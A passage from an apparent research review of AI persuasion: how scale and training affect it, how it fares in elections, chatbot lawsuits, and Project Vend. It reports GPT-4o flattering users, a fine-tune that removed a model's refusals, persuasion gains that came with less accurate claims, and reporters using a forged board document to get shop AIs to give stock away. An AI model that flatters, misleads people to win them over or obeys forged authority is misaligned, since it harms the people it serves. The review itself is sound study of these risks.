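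The researchers measured scale by the computing used in pretraining, which is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of text. If *C* is that number in units of 10²¹ operations, their line for the models tuned only for chat in the first experiment is

effect = 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀ *C*.

Every tenfold increase in computing adds 1.83 points. For the largest Llama, *C* is about 36,450, and the line gives 8.8 points, close to the measured 8.7. All ten models had the same post-training, so the difference between a 1-point effect and a 9-point effect must come mostly from pretraining.

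Alibaba's own chat version of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 8.7 points, compared with 6.3 for the researchers' version, which was trained on UltraChat without feedback. Both started from the same base model, so Alibaba's post-training added about 2.4 points more than UltraChat did. The version without feedback still had 72% of the effect of Alibaba's version. This is only one pair of models, and it isn't possible to tell which part of Alibaba's training helped.

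The other complication is that ChatGPT wrote the UltraChat conversations. The researchers had to filter out replies containing phrases like "As an AI language model". Human ratings had shaped ChatGPT's style, so the open models may have picked up some of the benefit of that feedback by copying that style, even though they had no practice themselves.

### Size and single messages

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested written messages instead of conversations. The researchers had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. All but two of the models were open base models that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same 10,000 general instructions and answers. A model of average size in the sample moved opinions by 5.8 points,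 and each doubling in the number of parameters added about 0.9 points. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by human researchers.

Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because they more often wrote coherent text, stayed on the subject and argued for the correct side. When the researchers adjusted for all three, larger models were no longer significantly more persuasive. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the largest models in the test, already had perfect scores on all three, and they weren't significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. To persuade people with a 200-word message, a model may need little more than the ability to write a competent argument.

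In a pilot study with 2,325 people, the same team found no significant difference in persuasiveness between Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 2 and versions the team had fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. This fits the idea that expensive feedback adds little, but it seems to conflict with the 2.4 points that Alibaba's post-training added to Qwen. The pilot may have been too small to detect such a gap, or feedback may help more in conversation, where a model has to respond to what a person has just written and can lose track of the discussion.

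### Training on conversations with known results

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues trained models specifically to persuade, using data from the first. They tried two methods, separately and together, on Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

One method was supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations. To find these, the researchers predicted each person's final rating from their first rating, the issue, their demographics and other details. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final rating most exceeded the prediction. For example, if the predicted rating was 48 and the person ended at 70, the conversation had done 22 points better than expected. The researchers also left out conversations with the weakest models, then trained the Llama models to imitate 9,270 of the conversations that remained.

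This raised the models' effect by only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. Similarly, in the Reddit experiment, fine-tuning on winning comments did not make a model more persuasive. In both cases, the examples used for training may have succeeded mostly by luck. Suppose the quality of a model's arguments varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 2 points, and unpredictable differences between people add variation with a standard deviation of 20. The best quarter of conversations would beat the prediction by about 25 points on average, but better arguments would account for only about 0.25 of those points, which is all a model could gain by copying them perfectly.

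The other method used a reward model, which the researchers built in four steps.

1. They collected 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, each with the person's ratings before and after.
2. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so that a seven-turn conversation became seven training examples of increasing length.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how far the person's opinion would have moved by the end. It also had to predict the person's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks helped to stop it memorising its examples.
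4. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn. The reward model scored all of them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This worked much better than imitation, as the table shows. The figures are effects in percentage points.

| Training | Llama, 8 billion | Llama, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 6.7 | 7.8 |
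| Reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The researchers report the rise from 5.9 to 9.0 as a 51% increase, the largest gain from training. With the reward model, the small Llama 8B was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the combined system was not small and would cost more to run than Llama 8B alone.

The reward model has an advantage over imitation because it compares replies to the same person at the same moment, when that person's stubbornness is the same for all 12. If the candidates' true effects vary with a standard deviation of σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of *r* with those effects, picking the best of 12 gains about

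1.63 × *r* × σ.

With σ = 2 points and *r* = 0.4, for example, the gain would be 1.3 points. The formula may also explain why the reward model added only 0.6 points on average to commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The researchers suspect that these models write much the same reply every time, which would make σ small.

This counts as practice here because the results of real attempts fed back into the system, although only the reward model learned from them and the network that wrote the replies never changed. The training used more than five times as many conversations as the professional canvassers in the later contest had typically held in their careers. The reward model accounted for about a third of the small Llama's effect and a fifth of the large one's, and the rest was there before this training.

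The researchers link the gain to facts, because replies chosen by the reward model contained more fact-checkable claims, but the increase was only 1.15 claims per conversation. Across their different instructions, each additional claim went with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion, so 1.15 claims would explain about 0.35 points of an average gain of 2.3. This estimate is rough, since a claim may add more persuasion in a conversation that has few of them. Still, the reward model seems to have learned more than a preference for facts. Perhaps it learned which facts to use or how to respond to a particular objection, which would be hard to learn without seeing how people reacted.

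### A small study with the opposite pattern

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) also added training in stages in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. But they found that imitation helped and learning from preferences did not. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read either neutral statements or persuasive texts on ten issues, including statehood for Puerto Rico and the future of the penny. Each persuasive text addressed its reader's background and values.

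The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions and that someone else had altered to refuse fewer requests. The model still refused to write persuasively, so they fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train it on the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 experiment. Finally, they paired arguments for the same claim where one had moved its reader more than 2 points further than the other on Anthropic's seven-point scale, and trained the model to make the more successful argument in each pair more likely relative to the other.

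| Text | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral statement | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model, after supervised training on arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model, after preference training as well | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Supervised training raised the average change by 0.075. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the gain was 0.30 standard deviations (*d* = 0.30). Preference training added a further *d* = 0.03, far too small to distinguish from chance. But with groups of about 175 people, the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.24, so preference training could still produce a useful gain.

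The two studies may not conflict. Dalmiere and colleagues' model had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so it had a lot to learn from a set of ordinary arguments. The Llama models in the British study could already argue well before they were trained on successful conversations. The studies also differed in their preference training. Dalmiere and colleagues reused a single small dataset that the model had already seen in the previous stage, and its pairs compared arguments by other writers. The British study's reward model learned from 56,283 conversations with AI persuaders.

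GPT-4's result is harder to believe. The model did no better than the neutral statements (*d* = −0.01), even though it was told to persuade and given information about each reader. GPT-4 has also changed people's opinions in many larger experiments. In a supplementary analysis, Dalmiere and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 did better than the neutral statements at every starting attitude they examined, which is hard to reconcile with the two having equal averages. The study also had no preregistered plan. It provides some evidence that imitating arguments can make a weak persuader better, but little evidence about commercial chatbots.

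### What researchers learned on the models' behalf

People can test many instructions on a model and keep the best one, which is a form of practice that doesn't change the model's weights. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave their models one of eight instructions. The gains in the table are averages over all three experiments, compared with asking the model to be as persuasive as it can. The claims are from the third experiment.

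| Instruction | Gain in points | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give new facts and evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Argue like a politician in a debate | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Point out that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Listen first, then argue | −1.5 | 2.4 |
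| Be as persuasive as possible | – | 4.3 |

Models instructed to give facts moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models given the basic instruction. Models given descriptions of every strategy and free to use any of them did worse than those instructed to give facts. Their training text included a great deal about persuasion, but they couldn't identify which approach would work best for them. The researchers found that out by testing the instructions on thousands of people.

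Later studies reused the instruction to persuade with information from these trials. It appeared in the contest against debaters and canvassers, and in one half of Chen and colleagues' experiment on immigration and the minimum wage. The AI in the contest therefore benefited from other people's trials, even if it had no practice of its own. If the 27% gain also applied there, a basic instruction would have reduced the AI's effect from about 13 points to about 10, roughly level with the coached debaters' 9.7. The short, slow version of the AI, which tied with the debaters, might have lost. This is only a guess, because nobody tested the basic instruction in the contest.

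Little information passed to the models this way. The advice "Give people new facts" fits in one sentence, and a human persuader could follow it too. The debaters got much the same advice from the AI's instructions, which they read during their coaching.

Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens first, did worst, although campaigners developed it for door-to-door conversations with voters. It may not suit a nine-minute text chat, or models may be bad at it. If practice matters for any of these strategies, it probably matters for this one, because drawing someone out takes judgement about when to speak and when to wait, while a model can supply facts from what it read in pretraining.

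Knowing more about the person helped very little. The researchers gave models people's initial views and reasons, and in some versions also used their demographics and politics in training. Averaged over these methods, personal information added 0.4 points, an effect small enough that earlier experiments could easily have missed it.

### More facts and more errors

The instruction to give facts also made models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of two professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% of all claims did. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% with the instruction to give facts and 78% with the other instructions.

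That version of GPT-4o is also the clearest case of a developer's training changing both persuasiveness and accuracy. It moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, while its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The gain in persuasion was larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in pretraining. They attribute the difference to post-training, but OpenAI's methods are not public. Raters may have rewarded replies that seemed well informed, or OpenAI may have changed the model for reasons unrelated to ratings.

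The errors themselves don't seem to persuade people. Telling the largest Llama to make things up raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but made it no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims didn't have larger effects either, after adjusting for the total number of claims. A model pushed to produce many facts probably runs out of good ones and starts making mistakes.

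To estimate what a campaign could achieve by combining everything that worked, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They averaged 22.5 claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Training with a reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points, while training them to imitate successful conversations raised it by 4.9. A developer who trains a model only to change opinions has no reason to expect it to become more truthful.

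### The missing experiment

No study so far has compared a base model, its post-trained versions and people on the same persuasion task. The nearest comparisons are incomplete. The British study tuned its base models on ChatGPT's conversations before testing them and had no human persuaders. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, mentions an experiment in which ChatGPT was more persuasive than its predecessor GPT-3, but ChatGPT was also a more advanced model, so feedback may not explain the gain.

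A better experiment would test one open model at four stages: as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after ordinary preference training, and after feedback on persuasion. Human persuaders would argue for the same positions under the same limits on length and time, so that typing speed didn't decide the result. All the models would get the same simple instruction, which the researchers would write without testing it on anyone first.

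The base model continues text instead of following requests, so researchers could present the chat as a transcript of a discussion between a voter and a skilled campaigner, let the model write the campaigner's next message, and stop it before it writes the voter's reply. The model could still do poorly because it kept losing track of its role, rather than because it couldn't persuade. Comparing it with the version that had only supervised fine-tuning would help to show which was the cause, as long as people had written the example conversations. The base model should also be trained only on text written before late 2022, since newer collections contain a lot of chatbot writing that human ratings have already shaped.

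This experiment would be small by the standards of the field. If final ratings vary by about 15 points among people who started with the same view, roughly 900 conversations per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Six groups (four versions of the model, human persuaders and a control group) would need about 5,400 conversations in total, a small fraction of the number in the British study.

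## Does success in a short conversation carry over to the world?

Researchers paid nearly everyone in the persuasion experiments to stay for a whole conversation. Voters, customers and colleagues can ignore a message or walk away, so an AI that persuades people in studies may have much less influence elsewhere. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of effective AI persuasion in elections and on social media and found almost none.

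Tadepalli thinks the experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and tend to trust the AI by default, whereas a canvasser has to keep a stranger from closing the door. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argues that attention is harder to get than agreement. He cites Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The total falls by only a quarter to a half even though writing the messages costs almost nothing.

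### Chatbots that text voters

Before the 2026 midterm elections, some American campaigns used chatbots to text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, these were language models given campaign-approved material, and they could hold thousands of conversations a day. Tadepalli, citing the same article, writes that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. About two or three in every thousand targeted voters therefore stayed that long.

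Other figures are similar. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor had a chatbot text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political puts the reply rate at 5–10%. But he also says the firm had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred messages. Both rates could be right if each person received several messages.

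Even very persuasive conversations would change few votes at these reply rates. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on tuition fees, a chat raised support for the policy by about 20 percentage points. If texting had the same effect on everyone who replied, a campaign with a 1.7% reply rate would win over about 0.34% of the voters it texted. In Wisconsin, 10,000 replies would produce about 2,000 new supporters. Taylor won by a wide margin, so we can't tell from the result whether the chatbot helped.

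The low reply rate is weak evidence of how well the AI converses. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a person writes and sends the first message in almost all cases, and the AI takes over only if the voter answers. Voters are also tired of these messages, and one woman in Ohio said she sometimes received five a day. To find out whether AI is worse than people at these conversations, a campaign would have to assign a random half of its voters to human volunteers and compare the results.

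### Advertisements and polls

Campaigns spent $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). The Republicans then lost heavily. According to Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), the Democrat James Talarico won his Senate race in Texas despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates. Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

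These ads are poor evidence about persuasion in conversation. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counts any political ad generated or enhanced with AI tools, so a person may have written the script, and viewers couldn't reply. The $187 million spent on AI ads was also less than 3% of spending on all ads, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

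Tadepalli finds the polls more convincing. If AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, the Republicans, who paid for most of them, should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, such as one party's supporters being less willing to answer. They would also already include any votes AI had won before the last survey. And an effect of 0.34 points, the figure in the texting example, would be too small to detect next to a four-point error.

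Few campaigns seem to have used live AI conversations. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, hoped to work with more than 100 campaigns in 2026 and had reached about half that number when NPR spoke to it. In April, a Republican operative quoted in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) still described AI agents phoning voters as something for the future. The midterms therefore mainly tested AI-made video, which is closer to an ordinary advertisement than to the conversations in the experiments.

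### Would anyone notice successful persuasion?

Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's reports on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In the first report, from May 2024, OpenAI rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. None scored above 2. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

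This fits the view that the hard part is finding an audience. However, those operations used models that are more than two years old, and OpenAI can report only the operations it catches. An operation that persuaded people in private messages could leave no public trace, and those people might believe they had changed their minds for their own reasons. The secret Reddit experiment is a partial counterexample. Its bots changed users' minds while posing as people, but those users had asked for arguments.

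Successful campaigns may also keep quiet about using AI. Companies that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients avoid publicity, partly to protect a competitive advantage and partly because they don't know how the public would react. If AI were winning elections by large margins, someone would probably have noticed, but smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

Model refusals are a less likely explanation. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote conspiracy theories in a study by Costello and colleagues, but an influence operation can choose a model that complies or run an open one on its own computers.

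In Kalla's eight-week experiment, quiet persuasion had little effect. This is better evidence than any of these cases because people were randomly assigned to groups. Kalla concludes that experiments like those in earlier sections probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users to argue about politics.

But some voters start that conversation themselves. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes campaigns that try to shape what chatbots tell people who ask about the candidates. These voters have chosen the topic and want an answer, so getting their attention is much less of a problem. A biased answer to a direct question could therefore have a larger effect than the small one Kalla found for the quiet chatbot.

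### Between the median person and the median professional

Linch's reason for ranking current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion is similar to Tadepalli's evidence. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and changing what whole groups take for granted. The professionals are people such as salespeople and diplomats. A model could be superb in a ten-minute argument and still rank low, because such arguments are only a small part of what the scale covers.

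The experiments are Linch's main reason for considering the higher end of the range. Linch also suspects that they understate what models can do, since researchers face practical and ethical limits that a real manipulator would ignore. As a possible sign of this, Linch notes that GPT-4o was at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test, while the Reddit bots were at the 98th. That gap is weak evidence of hidden ability because the two percentiles measure different things (see the Reddit section). The Reddit bots' use of invented identities is better evidence, because most experiments don't allow that tactic.

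The ranking depends mostly on how few effects have been seen outside studies, though Linch admits some exceptions. It should therefore rise if someone showed, with a proper control group, that an AI had persuaded many people who hadn't agreed to listen. It should fall if campaigns had models talk to large random samples of voters and still found no effect.

### Persuading people to act

Opinions also matter less to a campaign than what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In conversations lasting about seven minutes, models tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and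 agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

In the first experiment, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than a control group that discussed something neutral, and they gave the organisation about 8 pence more from their bonus. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely to sign. The effect on a task in which people clicked a screen to raise money was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty.

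The researchers then asked whether the methods that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. They compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second. The correlations were 0.05 and 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. On average, the conversations increased both support and signatures, but how much a method increased one was at most weakly related to how much it increased the other.

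With so few methods to compare, these correlations are very imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

The results for individual instructions are more informative, because the researchers assigned those at random. In the first experiment, telling models to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, the information strategy increased signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the methods increased it by 23.7.

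Persuasion therefore seems to depend on the number of facts for opinions, but not for this kind of action. The ranking of persuaders might also differ for actions. Champion debaters did better than canvassers at changing opinions, but nobody compared the two at getting signatures. Models did best at prompting action when they could choose their own tactics, whereas in the earlier British experiments on opinions, free choice did worse than just giving facts. The models therefore seem to have chosen reasonable tactics, at least for actions.

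The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the cause, but most of the signatures they produced came from people who did. A campaign could therefore use such conversations to get its own supporters to act, even without converting any opponents. But the researchers had again paid people to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort. The team suggests that the main obstacle to changing behaviour with AI may be getting people to engage, since all eight strategies worked fairly well once people did.

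Advice can affect actions without changing beliefs much. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), some participants in a survey of about 4,000 Americans talked to an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but did little to change their understanding of economics. The participants wanted the advice, so the AI didn't have to overcome any resistance.

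### Long relationships with chatbots

The most serious claims of AI influence concern people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day for months. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits accusing the company of contributing to suicides or delusions.

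These are allegations, and a legal complaint contains only the messages one side selected from what may be thousands. Even a complete transcript can't show what someone would have done without the chatbot. The cases describe daily contact, trust and detailed knowledge of the person's troubles, none of which the campaign chatbots had. If courts or researchers confirm the accounts, they will be strong evidence that access to a person matters more than skill in a single conversation.

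Research so far supports more modest conclusions. In 2025, Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

The evidence that training can make a chatbot more agreeable is clearer. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. The update came two weeks after Raine's death, so it can't explain that case, but it shows that some of a chatbot's influence over regular users may come from practice on them.

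### Claude runs a shop

Running a business requires dealing with the same people for weeks, and some of them will try to take advantage. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs tested Claude in this role with Project Vend, in which it ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the products, set the prices, ordered stock and talked to customers on Slack, while people did the physical work.

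In the first phase, which lasted about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money, and many of its mistakes were social. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. It offered Anthropic's employees 25% off, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to the discounts, then resumed them within days. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

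In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The AI now had a system for keeping track of customers, and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic also appointed another AI as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

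A version of the shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom did much worse. Reporters persuaded the AI to give its stock away. When an AI chief executive stepped in to restore order, they used a forged document to convince both AIs that the board had suspended the chief executive's powers. Newer models might not fall for this, but the newsroom was a harder test than a persuasion experiment because the reporters were trying to win and could keep inventing new tricks.

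### Practice, or memory, access and standing?

Some of these failures had little to do with a lack of practice. An AI that ends its discounts and then brings them back needs a reliable record of its decisions, and one that sells below cost needs to look up the cost. The improvement in the second phase suggests that records and rules helped a good deal, but the model changed at the same time, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

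Anthropic suspected that many of the remaining problems came from training the models to be helpful. If so, the shopkeeper had practiced the wrong thing, because raters who reward a chatbot for pleasing the person it is talking to teach it a habit that customers can exploit. A model with less of this training might drive a harder bargain but be worse at keeping customers.

A human shopkeeper who doubted the forged document could have phoned a director or walked down the corridor to ask. An AI can check only if it suspects that something is wrong and someone has given it a trusted way to do so.

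Influence also depends on a person's standing. A model can write a convincing threat to resign, for example, but it can't carry out the threat because it has no job. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) compared models' replies in simulated everyday conversations with popular Reddit comments on the same questions. Models appealed to logic in 69% of their replies, and people in 23%. People relied more on negative emotions and personal experience, and sometimes used time pressure, social norms or threats. The researchers point out that these tactics need social leverage, which models either lack or have learned to avoid using.

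*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) gives a human example from the US Senate of the 1950s. Lyndon Johnson became the Democratic leader, a position with almost no formal authority, and treated all 203 committee seats as things he could trade. He learned which seats senators wanted, arranged exchanges that suited them, and collected favours in return. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they still made deals with him because he could deliver what he offered.

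Binder thinks an AI could do the same on a much larger scale, by keeping track of what far more people want. It might learn the method by reading about Johnson, but it would still need people to tell it what they wanted and some way to deliver what it promised in return. Binder expects that an AI known for solving people's problems would gradually gain both, because each success would bring it more requests and more private information. If that is right, the AI lacks only a position to start from, and it could acquire one without first becoming better at conversation.

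Practice could still make a large difference, and in some cases the feedback would be fast. Winning attention looks like one of the hardest skills to learn from text, but a political campaign can measure it in a day. The campaign could send each of 100 opening messages to a different group of 10,000 voters and count the replies. A rise in the reply rate from 1.7% to 2.2% would be fairly easy to detect. Developers could use this kind of trial for training, but it would bother a million people.

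Trust is much harder to practise. A customer who stops believing an AI usually just leaves, and an employee who loses faith in a manager may say nothing for months. A rival who finds a weakness has good reason to hide it until it is worth exploiting. Better memory would help an AI recognise a trick it had seen before, but the reporters in the newsroom could always try a new one.
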